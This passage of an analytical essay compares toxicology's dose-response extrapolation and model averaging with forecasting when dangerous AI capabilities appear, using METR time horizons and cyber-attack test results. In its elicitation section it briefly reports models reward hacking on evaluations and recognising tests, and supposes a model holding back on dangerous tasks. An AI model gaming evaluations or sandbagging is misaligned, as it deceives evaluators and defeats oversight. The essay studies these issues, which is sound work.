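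The comparison is less exact for extrapolation. Toxicologists use key events to reason from high doses to low ones. Howe's precursor gives warning within a single training run, so a company could use it to decide whether to pause that run, but not to predict the next, larger model's capabilities before training begins.

False alarms are also the less dangerous kind of error. A developer who pauses for one loses time and money, but an ability that develops without the precursor triggers no alarm. EPA's draft on formaldehyde carries the same risk because it relies on irritation coming before cancer. Its argument would fail if formaldehyde caused cancer without irritation, but not if some irritation never led to cancer. The precursor appeared first in all 30 of Howe's ordinary runs, but two-layer networks may have only one way to learn to copy. Larger networks may have several ways to acquire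 an ability, and a monitor designed around one could miss the others.

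## How have dangerous capabilities arrived in frontier models?

Researchers have tried most of these forecasting methods on small models or harmless abilities. The history of frontier models, the most capable of their time, also offers evidence on whether dangerous capabilities appear gradually or at a threshold. The most important episode so far is the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which looks like a threshold on some measures and ordinary progress on others.

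### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely shared chart of time horizons. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

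P = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here P is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, σ is the logistic function, and α sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

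The curve is smooth on average, but success on individual tasks is often all-or-nothing. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts at about a third, failed in all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts are too few to show that a model will always succeed or fail, since one with a 90% chance of success would succeed in all six about half the time. Still, much of the smoothness comes from the variety of tasks, just as people with different sharp thresholds produce a smooth curve for a population. A forecaster worried about one particular attack therefore can't assume it will follow the average.

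*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace later picked up, with ryan_greenblatt (2025) putting the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. According to the same post, there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The expansion went ahead, but progress became only about 50% faster, without any very large jumps.

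The fastest well-documented step came in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of just under five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours ten weeks later, a doubling every eight weeks. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

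She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two ranges overlap so much that part of the apparent burst may be noise.

Results from late 2026 look more like a steady, fast trend. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon would grow to about 39 hours after a year of doubling every four months, but to only 16 after a year of doubling every seven months. The faster trend fits the reported result well, but METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the two models' horizons come from different tests.

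### Mythos Preview on two scales

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a very wide interval, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model released two months after Opus 4.6 should reach about 17 hours, so a horizon of 16 hours would not be evidence of a jump. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) had predicted about 16 hours before METR tested the model, by fitting a curve to earlier models' benchmark scores and horizons. METR's result does not confirm that prediction or rule out a large jump, because "16 hours or more" is also compatible with 60 hours.

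Progress looks different on Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score using a method from the research organisation Epoch AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, scored only about 1 point above the line, within the margin of error.

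Two models from one company, released nine days apart, support opposite conclusions about onset. The most likely reason is size, since Mythos models are larger than Opus models. A chart of ability by release date shows a jump when a company starts selling a bigger model, even if ability rises smoothly with size. Plotting ability against training compute might remove the jump, but outsiders don't have reliable compute figures for these models.

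Later data suggest that a one-off jump explains only part of the change. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal records at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they estimated scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well.

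These descriptions of the past lead to different forecasts:

| What happened | Progress expected in the next year, at the old pace |
|---|---|
| A single jump, then the old slope | 1 year's worth |
| A jump, then a steeper slope | 1.6 years' worth |
| A steeper slope throughout | 1.9 years' worth |

METR's evidence counts against the first row, but choosing between the other two is harder. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and acknowledge that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

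*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. If better models speed up the development of their successors, a trend fitted to past models will underestimate the abilities of later ones, even if no ability has a threshold.

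Insiders can have trouble telling when a dangerous capability arrived, even in retrospect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it only "plausible" that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Did earlier models give warning of cyberattacks?

Cybersecurity has the best public record of a dangerous capability arriving, because testers can automatically check whether an attack worked. The main test is the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Folkerts and colleagues described in 2026. The table shows its results alongside those from Anthropic's Firefox experiment and METR's time horizons.

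| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | about 12 hours | 16 hours or more | up by at least a third |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | up by 38% |
| Full attacks completed | none | 3 in 10 | from zero |
| Working attacks on Firefox | 2 | 181 | about 90-fold |

Earlier results gave reason to expect a model that could complete the attack before long. Opus 4.6 was already partly succeeding on both cyber tests, and the institute had found that progress was accelerating.

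The size of the step was much harder to foresee. In February, the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model arriving two months later should have managed tasks about a third longer, but Mythos Preview did better than that. GPT-5.5, from a different company, also beat the trend, which makes it less likely that Mythos was an outlier and suggests that the estimated trend was probably too slow.

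METR's general measure would not have given a better forecast. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the network attack. If the attack had been a typical METR task, Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, should have completed it a little less than half the time, but it never did. Evaluators who relied on METR's chart would have expected success too early.

Real attackers also have choices that the test leaves out. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat an attack as a chain in which every phase must succeed, but allow for more than one way in. If phishing works with probability p and exploiting a software flaw with probability q, and the two are independent, an attacker who tries both gets in with probability

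1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p at 30% and q at 20%, that comes to 44%. The 32-step test prescribes the route of attack so that results are comparable between models. A model that is poor at that route but good at another could therefore be dangerous while still scoring low. But the simulation has no defenders, so scores can also overstate how dangerous a model would be against a defended target.

Crime statistics can't show when the danger began. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If AI added $50 billion a year, the increase would be 10% of the central estimate, too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the baseline.

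### Why biology is harder to date

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success would do. They could fill in rough values for cyberattacks, but when they applied the formula to biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any numerical threshold.

Part of the reason is that attempts are very rare, so there is no series of incidents to count. Much of the work is also physical. A program can check whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded, but finding out whether a novice can grow cells or assemble a virus takes a laboratory, harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials, and months of supervision. Asking a model written questions about laboratory work is much cheaper, but a good score shows only that the model has relevant knowledge,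 not that a novice could use it in a laboratory.

The most direct evidence comes from controlled trials, in which some people get help from a model and others don't. Because these trials have to be small, they can make a gradual increase look like a threshold. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a laboratory task unaided, and a trial puts 75 people in each group. The trial would have about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the model raised the success rate to 20%, but only about a one-in-five chance if it raised the rate to 10%. Trials of steadily improving models could therefore produce several null results and then a clear effect, even though the benefit had been growing all along.

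Trials are also too slow to show precisely when a dangerous capability first appeared. If a trial takes eight months from planning to publication and time horizons double every four months, the newest models at publication can handle tasks four times as long as the newest models could when planning began. A positive result shows that the capability existed by the time of the trial, but earlier models that nobody tested this way may also have had it.

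### Tests that run out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need many tasks that it fails. METR's suite for early 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. METR was extrapolating beyond the range it had tested, as a toxicologist does when estimating a dose below the lowest one tested.

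Even within that range there were few long tasks. If a model completes 7 of 10 tasks of a certain length, its true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Such a test gives much the same result whether the improvement is modest or enormous.

The choice of curve matters more as fewer tasks are long enough to challenge new models. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its usual formula would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If the data are changed so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its estimated 50% horizon falls by about a quarter, despite the better record. This happens because fewer failures on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

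In November 2026 METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included longer tasks and some that require judgement. The full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR employees considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

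Models may perform much worse on ordinary work than on clean tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than extrapolated. Company research differs from an attack on a company, but both involve unclear goals and unexpected obstacles, so dangerous abilities may also reach the real world well after they appear in tests.

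### Scores that are too low

A test result depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses software to run it, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It also checks that the model had a large enough text budget. The score is still a lower bound on the model's ability, since an attacker with more time might find a better set-up.

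The bound is not strict, because models sometimes cheat. METR has people review suspicious runs for reward hacking, but any cases they miss raise the score.

Incomplete elicitation can also make an ability seem to jump. If two models are equally capable, but testers bring out half of the first one's ability and nine-tenths of the second's, the second will seem 1.8 times as capable. Each score is a lower bound on that model's ability, but the difference between the scores can be larger than the real improvement. Evaluators who want to know how suddenly an ability appeared should therefore retest the older model with the newer methods, which is tedious but costs little compared with training.

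A model might also perform below its ability because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found internal signs of such recognition in Mythos Preview about six times as often as the model mentioned it. Recognising a test is not the same as holding back, and most evaluations would look the same either way. But if a model did hold back on dangerous tasks, evaluators would see repeated failure until someone found a way round the behaviour. The date of the first success would then reflect the evaluators' methods rather than the growth of the ability. Toxicologists don't have this problem when they count tumours in rats, because tumour growth doesn't depend on whether the animal recognises the experiment.

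### No natural unit of capability

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to asking whether AI progress is sudden. Comparing the sizes of two improvements requires an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Lewis argues that nobody has such a scale for AI capability, so the available scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

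The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks like a sudden leap when measured in hours, but a fairly ordinary improvement when measured in doublings or raw score. The time horizon rose by 7.1 hours, more than the 4.9 hours gained in all of AI's previous history. That is 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between one-minute tasks and Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that each doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's tasks, so the step added about 8 points to the raw score.

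Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in horizons has more to do with people than with AI, because the time someone needs for a task tends to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. If so, a model whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. Time is a reasonable axis for economic purposes, since employers pay for work by the hour, but that doesn't make it a measure of ability.

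Measuring task length on a logarithmic scale doesn't solve the problem either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time tasks take humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly became more difficult for the models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a constant rate would seem to advance quickly through the first range and then slow down.

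Indices that combine many benchmarks have a related weakness. Epoch AI's formula assumes that every benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve of the same basic form as ability rises, and the size of each step on the index depends on that assumption. Epoch AI reports that its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. These two findings may not corroborate each other, because Lewis points out that evaluators moved from simple tasks to long, multi-step ones at about the same point on both scales. Success on multi-step tasks rises more sharply with skill, so the new tests could have produced a bend in both charts. This explanation fits the data, but Lewis considers it far from proven.

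Rescaling an axis changes how steep a curve looks, but it cannot create or remove a true break. Evaluators, however, can only measure separate models, and the rise between any two of them can look gradual on one scale and steep on another. For example, if the success rate rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2 and then to 199 in 200, the first step multiplies the rate by a hundred and the second nearly doubles it. In log-odds, the scale on which a logistic curve is a straight line, the two steps are equal.

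Chemical regulators plot risk against dose, and a milligram is the same amount at every dose. An experiment could therefore, in principle, contradict the claim that risk is proportional to dose. The claim that danger is proportional to capability has no definite meaning until someone specifies a unit of capability. Training compute has a proper unit, but it is only a rough proxy for capability.

### Why forecasters still use the indices

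Ranking is enough for many purposes. An evaluator deciding which models need expensive tests only has to know which are probably the strongest. Lewis accepts that higher scores are usually evidence of greater ability, and adds that people can often judge that one gap is larger than another without a unit.

A trend can also be more reliable than the individual points on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons after allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five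 months either way. Errors that grow with task length would be more serious because they would also distort the doubling time. This could happen if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which the analysis could not test.

An index can be useful for prediction even if its units have no deeper meaning. Fithian's adjusted horizons predicted held-out results better than the usual horizons. He recommends publishing horizons with plots that show how well the time humans need for a task tracks its difficulty for AI, especially as tasks get longer.

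For questions about danger, Lewis prefers specific indicators, such as security incidents, insurance premiums and results on cyber tests, to measures of general capability. A forecaster can combine the two by using a general index to predict the probability that the next model will complete a particular attack, and then comparing the prediction with the result. The size of a point on the index doesn't matter, because the prediction and the result are both probabilities of success.

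## Can averaging over models replace choosing one?

To estimate the probability that the next AI model will complete a particular attack, a forecaster still has to fit a curve to past results, and several curves usually fit about equally well. Model averaging combines the predictions of all these curves, weighting each by its credibility. Toxicologists have used the method since about 2000 to estimate benchmark doses, and it generally works well within the range of observed doses. Far outside that range, the estimate depends mostly on the weights the analyst chose before seeing the data.

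### From several curves to one dose

The benchmark dose is the dose that produces a chosen extra risk, and its lower 95% confidence limit, the BMDL, is the usual point of departure. A BMDL from a single curve allows only for chance variation in the number of tumours, whereas one averaged over several curves also allows for the possibility that any one of them is wrong.

Assessors start by fitting every curve in a chosen set to the same data. They also give each curve k a prior probability πₖ, which expresses how plausible they found it before the experiment. Bayes' theorem then gives the curve's weight,

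wₖ = πₖmₖ / Σⱼ πⱼmⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the curves in the set. The quantity mₖ, called the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the observed tumour counts under curve k, averaged over all the values that the curve's constants might take. A flexible curve can produce many different results, so it gives less probability to each of them. Among curves that fit equally well, the simpler ones therefore tend to get more weight.

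Calculating mₖ exactly is laborious. A common shortcut replaces it with exp(−BICₖ/2), where BIC is the Bayesian information criterion,

BICₖ = −2 log Lₖ + pₖ log n.

Here Lₖ is the probability of the data under the curve's best-fitting constants, pₖ is the number of constants, and n is the number of animals. If two curves fit 200 animals equally well but one has an extra constant, the simpler curve gets about 14 (√200) times the weight. Some statisticians prefer Akaike's criterion (AIC), which replaces log n with 2 and would give the simpler curve 2.7 times the weight.

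The averaged risk at each dose is the weighted sum of the risks on the individual curves, R(d) = Σₖ wₖRₖ(d), and the benchmark dose is the dose at which this averaged curve reaches the chosen extra risk. To find its lower limit, assessors can simulate the experiment a few thousand times from the averaged curve, repeat the fitting and weighting each time, and take the 5th percentile of the resulting benchmark doses. In a fully Bayesian analysis, each curve instead yields a probability distribution for the benchmark dose. Assessors mix these distributions according to the weights and take the 5th percentile of the mixture.

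Wheeler and Bailer (2007), in *Properties of Model-Averaged BMDLs*, gave the example of titanium dioxide, a powder used in paint and plastics that has caused lung tumours in rats at high doses. They fitted nine curves and weighted them by AIC. The table shows four of them, with doses in square metres of particle surface per gram of lung and lower limits in brackets.

| Curve | Weight | Dose for 10% extra risk | Dose for 1% extra risk |
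|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 19% | 0.96 (0.84) | 0.30 (0.26) |
| Logistic | 15% | 1.01 (0.92) | 0.25 (0.21) |
| Log-probit | 13% | 1.01 (0.79) | 0.51 (0.20) |
| Linear (one-hit) | 1% | 0.80 (0.62) | 0.08 (0.06) |
| Average of all nine | | 1.01 (0.82) | 0.36 (0.12) |

The nine curves' estimates of the 10% dose ranged only from 0.80 to 1.04, so averaging them made little difference at that level. Their estimates of the 1% dose ranged from 0.08 to 0.52. The average's lower limit for the 1% dose was below that of every individual curve except the linear one, because it also reflected the differences among the curves.

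### How regulators use it

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has preferred model averaging since 2017 and moved to a fully Bayesian version in 2022. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) explain the change in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* and argue that combining several models generally works better than relying on the best-fitting one. The Bayesian version also lets assessors use findings from earlier studies, needs less computing than repeated simulation, and gives a result that is easier to interpret because it attaches a probability directly to the benchmark dose.

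For yes-or-no effects such as tumours, EFSA's standard set has eight curves, all with equal prior weight. Assessors may use unequal weights if they justify and document them. They must check that at least one curve fits well, because averaging does not correct for a set of curves that all fit badly.

EFSA also tells assessors to consider alternatives to using the result if the upper limit of the benchmark dose is more than 50 times the lower one, or if the benchmark dose is less than a tenth of the lowest dose tested. More and colleagues concede that these cut-offs have no theoretical basis. They advise against adding stronger priors afterwards to narrow an imprecise result. In one example with little data, the upper limit was more than 70 times the lower. Stronger priors narrowed the range, but could have biased the estimate if centred on the wrong dose.

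In the United States, the National Research Council and EPA's Science Advisory Board repeatedly urged EPA to find an alternative to selecting a single "best" curve. EPA (2016) acknowledged that the curves in its set had little biological basis. The agency's benchmark-dose software now offers Bayesian averaging for yes-or-no effects, again with equal weights unless the user changes them. EPA's *External Review of Bayesian Models and Model Averaging Software* (2018) reports that outside experts reviewed the method and that EPA adopted most of their suggestions. But EPA's *BMDS Modeling Methods* states that the agency offers no technical guidance on Bayesian averaging.

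The software does not use BIC. EPA's *Bayesian Dichotomous Analysis, including Model Averaging* explains that the error in BIC weights may persist however much data there is, whereas the error in the software's own approximation shrinks as data accumulate. But this approximation requires assessors to specify priors for the constants inside each curve as well as for the curves themselves. In workshop comments collected by EPA (2015), one expert warned that vague priors can distort an average. Suppose two curves fit equally well and start with equal weights, and an analyst makes the plausible range for one curve's slope ten times wider. Because most slopes in the new range fit badly, that curve's marginal likelihood falls about tenfold and its weight drops from 50% to 9%, even though its best fit to the data is unchanged.

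### What the simulations found

Statisticians can test averaging on simulated data because they know the true benchmark dose. A 95% lower limit should fall below the true dose in 95% of simulated experiments, and the share in which it actually does is called its coverage. Wheeler and Bailer tested 54 conditions, combining nine true curves with six patterns of response. For each condition, they simulated 2,000 experiments with four groups of 50 animals.

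When the target was 10% extra risk, an average of three flexible curves reached 95% coverage in 34 of the 54 conditions. Picking the best-fitting curve reached it in only 9 conditions, even though that method could choose from all nine formulas, including the true one. Averaging the benchmark doses from each curve, instead of averaging the curves and then finding the dose, reached it in only 15 conditions.

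Averaging did worst when the true curve was linear or nearly so. When it was linear, the limits from the three-curve average covered the true dose in 90 to 95% of experiments. Adding four less flexible curves reduced this to between 78 and 88%. The cause is the small number of tumours at low doses. In a group of 50 animals where about one tumour is expected, one or none is more likely than two or more. The data therefore tend to suggest a curve that starts flat and then steepens. The flexible curves fit this false bend, and averaging doesn't cancel their errors because they all understate the risk.

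Averaging over more curves sometimes worked better. For the dose giving 1% extra risk, which is often below the range an experiment can observe, the three-curve average's coverage fell to about 76% in some conditions, while the seven-curve average's stayed at or just below 95%.

Wheeler and Bailer (2008) found an even worse case in a companion study, *Comparing model averaging with other model selection strategies for benchmark dose estimation*. When they averaged doses over their original set of curves, which included none that rises steeply at first and then flattens, coverage was as low as 35% when the truth was linear. They then added five curves of that shape and dropped any curve that fitted badly, and coverage rose to at least 94% in all six linear conditions. The set needed curves on both sides of the true line so that their errors could offset each other.

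Wheeler and Bailer conclude that averaging moves the uncertainty from the choice of a model to the choice of which models to average. They also suggest giving the linear curve extra prior weight, because some of the most hazardous substances have roughly linear curves. That is sensible, but, much like EPA's linear default, it is partly a decision about which error to avoid.

### Below the tested doses

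These simulations concern extra risks of 1% and 10%, whereas regulators often want to limit risks to one in a million. In the earlier example of three curves through one point, a dose of 0.01 carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 on the linear curve and none on the threshold curve. If assessors give the linear curve a weight of 1% and the threshold curve 99%, the averaged risk is

0.01 × 1/10,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 in a million.

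The assessors are 99% sure that the dose is harmless, but the average risk is not zero. At any dose below the threshold, the average risk equals the linear curve's risk multiplied by the linear curve's weight. The average of a linear curve and a threshold curve therefore has no threshold, only a gentler slope, however small the linear curve's weight.

The experiment does little to determine that weight. Suppose the linear and threshold curves start at 50% each, and a group of 50 animals at a dose of 2.5 has no tumours. The chance of this result is 28% on the linear curve and 73% on the threshold curve, so the linear curve's weight falls to 28%. Four more tumour-free groups at the same dose would bring it just below 1%. But the quadratic curve predicts the same risk as the threshold curve at that dose, so testing more animals there would not help to choose between those two. When two curves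 have equal marginal likelihoods, the ratio of their weights stays the same as it was in the prior.

The choice of which models to average can rule out a threshold before any data are considered. No curve in EPA's software or in EFSA's set of eight for yes-or-no effects has a true threshold, so an assessor who uses either set unchanged gives thresholds a prior probability of zero. EPA also says that when sparse data suggest a "hockey-stick" shape, flat and then rising, its priors make the fitted curves smoother. Neither problem does much harm to a benchmark dose near the data, but together they make the average useless as evidence about whether a threshold exists.

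The same sets implicitly give weight to low-dose linearity. A logistic or probit curve has a slope above zero at zero dose, so it is nearly a straight line at very low doses. In the titanium dioxide example, these two curves and the linear one together had 30% of the weight. Toxicologists include the logistic and probit curves because they are standard and easy to fit, not because anyone thinks there is a 30% chance that titanium dioxide acts linearly.

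Researchers can include threshold models in the average. *The Effect of Dose and Timing of Dose*, a study of airborne particles and survival, included models with thresholds at various concentrations. It argues that if the averaged curve looks nothing like a threshold, the data give thresholds considerably less support than the alternatives. This inference is fair for concentrations that people in the study breathed. *Risk Estimation with Epidemiologic Data When Response Attenuates at High-Exposure Levels* describes another air-pollution analysis that used either neutral priors or priors favouring no threshold. Using both is good practice because the difference between the results shows how much the prior contributed.

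Averaging has favoured thresholds in other data. *Dose–responses from multi-model inference for the non-cancer disease mortality* applied it to atomic-bomb survivors and obtained clearly nonlinear curves with threshold doses. The researchers gave all the models equal priors because they wanted the model that fitted best, not necessarily the true one. A regulator who extrapolates below the data needs the true model, and a good fit at higher doses is only partial evidence that a model is true.

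### When will the ability appear?

An AI evaluator faces the same difficulty when extrapolating upward from models that have all failed. Suppose four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, have all scored 0 out of 50 on a dangerous task. The evaluator wants to know the probability of onset, defined as a success rate of at least 10%, within the next tenfold increase in compute.

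On a smooth curve, the success rate has been rising all along but is still too low to see. Only an unusually steep curve would take it to 10% in one step, so suppose this account gives a 2% chance of onset. A jump model holds that the ability is absent until some critical scale. If that scale is equally likely to lie in each of the next three tenfold steps, the chance of onset in the next one is 33%. With weight w on the jump model, the averaged probability is

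P = (1 − w) × 2% + w × 33%.

Equal weights give about 18%, and a 10% weight on the jump model gives about 5%. The table also includes a version of the jump model that spreads the critical scale over ten steps instead of three.

| Weight on the jump model | Onset spread over 3 steps | Onset spread over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% | 6% |
| 90% | 30% | 9% |

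The forecasts range from 3% to 30%, and the test results barely narrow that range. The jump model predicts that every attempt before onset will fail. If the smooth curve puts the largest AI model's success rate at 0.1%, it predicts a 95% chance that all 50 attempts will fail. Starting from equal weights, 50 failures would therefore raise the jump model's weight only to about 51% and lower the smooth curve's to about 49%. Further failures would reduce the weight on that smooth curve long before they reduced the weight on a steeper one.

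The record can also count against the jump model because the four AI models already span three tenfold steps. A forecaster who believed in a jump at the outset should have allowed for it to happen during those steps. If the jump model originally spread onset over six steps, half of its probability was on steps that have passed without a jump. Its weight therefore falls from 50% to about 33%, and the forecast for the next step falls from 18% to 12%. A forecaster who keeps redrawing the jump as "somewhere in the next three steps" ignores this evidence.

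The result from the next AI model will change the weights more. If they start equal, the jump model's weight rises to 94% if the ability appears and falls to about 40% if it doesn't. The weights therefore change most when the ability appears, which is the event the evaluator wanted to be warned about.

Evaluators need another source for the weights, and they could borrow either of two approaches from toxicology. The first is to use the history of similar cases. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts et al., 2026) reports a case study in which a prior built from several earlier studies improved the estimate. In AI, Du and colleagues found that on 4 of 12 tests, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to a certain level. Treating that as the frequency of jumps gives a weight of one-third and a forecast of 12%. However, 4 out of 12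 is compatible with a true frequency from 10% to 65%, which would put the forecast between 5% and 22%. Two of the four tests also used the same problems in different languages, and jumps in school mathematics may be a poor guide to jumps in cyberattack capability.

The other approach is to ask experts questions they can answer. Fang and colleagues found that toxicologists can more usefully estimate a median and a lower quartile for the benchmark dose than judge the abstract constants in a formula. Evaluators could likewise ask specialists for the scales by which they think the ability has a 50% and a 25% chance of having appeared. The answers would help set how widely the jump model spreads the probability of onset across scales, but would not show whether the specialists were right.

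### A contest between trends

No organisation appears to publish averaged forecasts of dangerous capabilities. The nearest existing practice is in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026), which compares eight candidate curves fitted to four measures of progress over time: Epoch AI's own capabilities index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code.

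The candidate curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI judged them by how well they predicted later results, not by how well they fitted the whole record. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured the error in its predictions, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff date. Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking changed when it dropped individual observations or short stretches of data.

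Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. On each of the three accelerating measures, several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

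Testing curves on later data is a better basis for weights than goodness of fit, because it measures how well each curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to. A forecaster could give more weight to curves with smaller errors and average their predictions. But if the errors were nearly equal, the weights would stay close to their starting values, so the choice of starting values would affect the forecast. Seven of the eight candidate curves allow progress to speed up, and none is a smooth curve that levels off. Equal starting weights would therefore build in a strong assumption about future progress, although the set was reasonable for Epoch AI's question of whether progress had accelerated.

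The winning curve also illustrates the problem of incomplete sets. Nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before those models existed, so a forecaster averaging over the available curves in early 2024 would have given the winning curve no weight. Wheeler and Bailer's first set could not offset its errors for the same reason. The next change in training methods may need a curve that nobody has proposed yet.

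One experiment with small AI models comes closer to true averaging. Hu and colleagues tested a neural network called LC-PFN, which other researchers had trained to perform Bayesian inference over learning curves. In effect, it weighs many possible general-purpose curves at once. It predicted test scores about as accurately as the logistic formula, but less accurately than the team's own network, which was trained on the progress of language models.

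### What the average leaves out

The most practical objection is that the set of models is arbitrary. Wheeler and Bailer noticed that the logistic and probit curves often gave nearly the same benchmark dose, so including both in effect counts one curve twice. In the onset example, a forecaster who gave equal weight to one smooth curve and three slightly different jump models would raise the probability from 18% to about 26% without any new evidence. Dividing the weight first between gradual and sudden onset, and then among the versions of each, removes this accidental double counting. But someone still has to choose the first division, and the method does not protect against possibilities nobody thought of.

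Critics can also object that a single averaged number looks more precise than it is. At the 2007 workshop on low-dose extrapolation, participants discussed averaging as a way to acknowledge uncertainty about models. They also saw an advantage in EPA's older uncertainty factors, which White and colleagues describe as better at conveying that any low-dose extrapolation is uncertain. Dividing by ten is plainly a convention, whereas readers may mistake "18%" for a measurement, even though half of that figure's basis is a weight the forecaster picked. Supporters of averaging can reply that choosing a single curve is worse in this respect, since it gives that curve a weight of 100% and omits the others.

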